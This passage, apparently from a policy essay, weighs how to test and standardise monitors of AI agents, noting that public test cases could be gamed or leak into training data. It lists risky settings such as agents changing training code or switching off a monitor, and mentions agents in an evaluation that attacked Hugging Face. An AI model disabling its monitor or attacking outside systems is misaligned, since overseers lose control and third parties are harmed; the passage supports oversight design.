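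A detection standard would address the problem of weak monitors, but it needs an agreed test. If the test cases were public, developers could tune their monitors to them, and the cases might end up in the training data of the models being monitored. An outside body would therefore have to hold a private set of cases and keep renewing it, and it would need access to each company's pipeline to run the test.

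These objections are stronger against a single percentage for all internal use than against a minimum monitoring requirement for a short list of dangerous settings, such as agents that can change training code, switch off a monitor or reach the open internet. A developer required to monitor every such session, list every workload it excludes, and publish the share of planted attacks that reaches a person could still choose its own method. This would add little work for companies that already claim nearly full coverage of their coding agents. Keeping the list of settings current would be harder, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation that few people would have listed before July.
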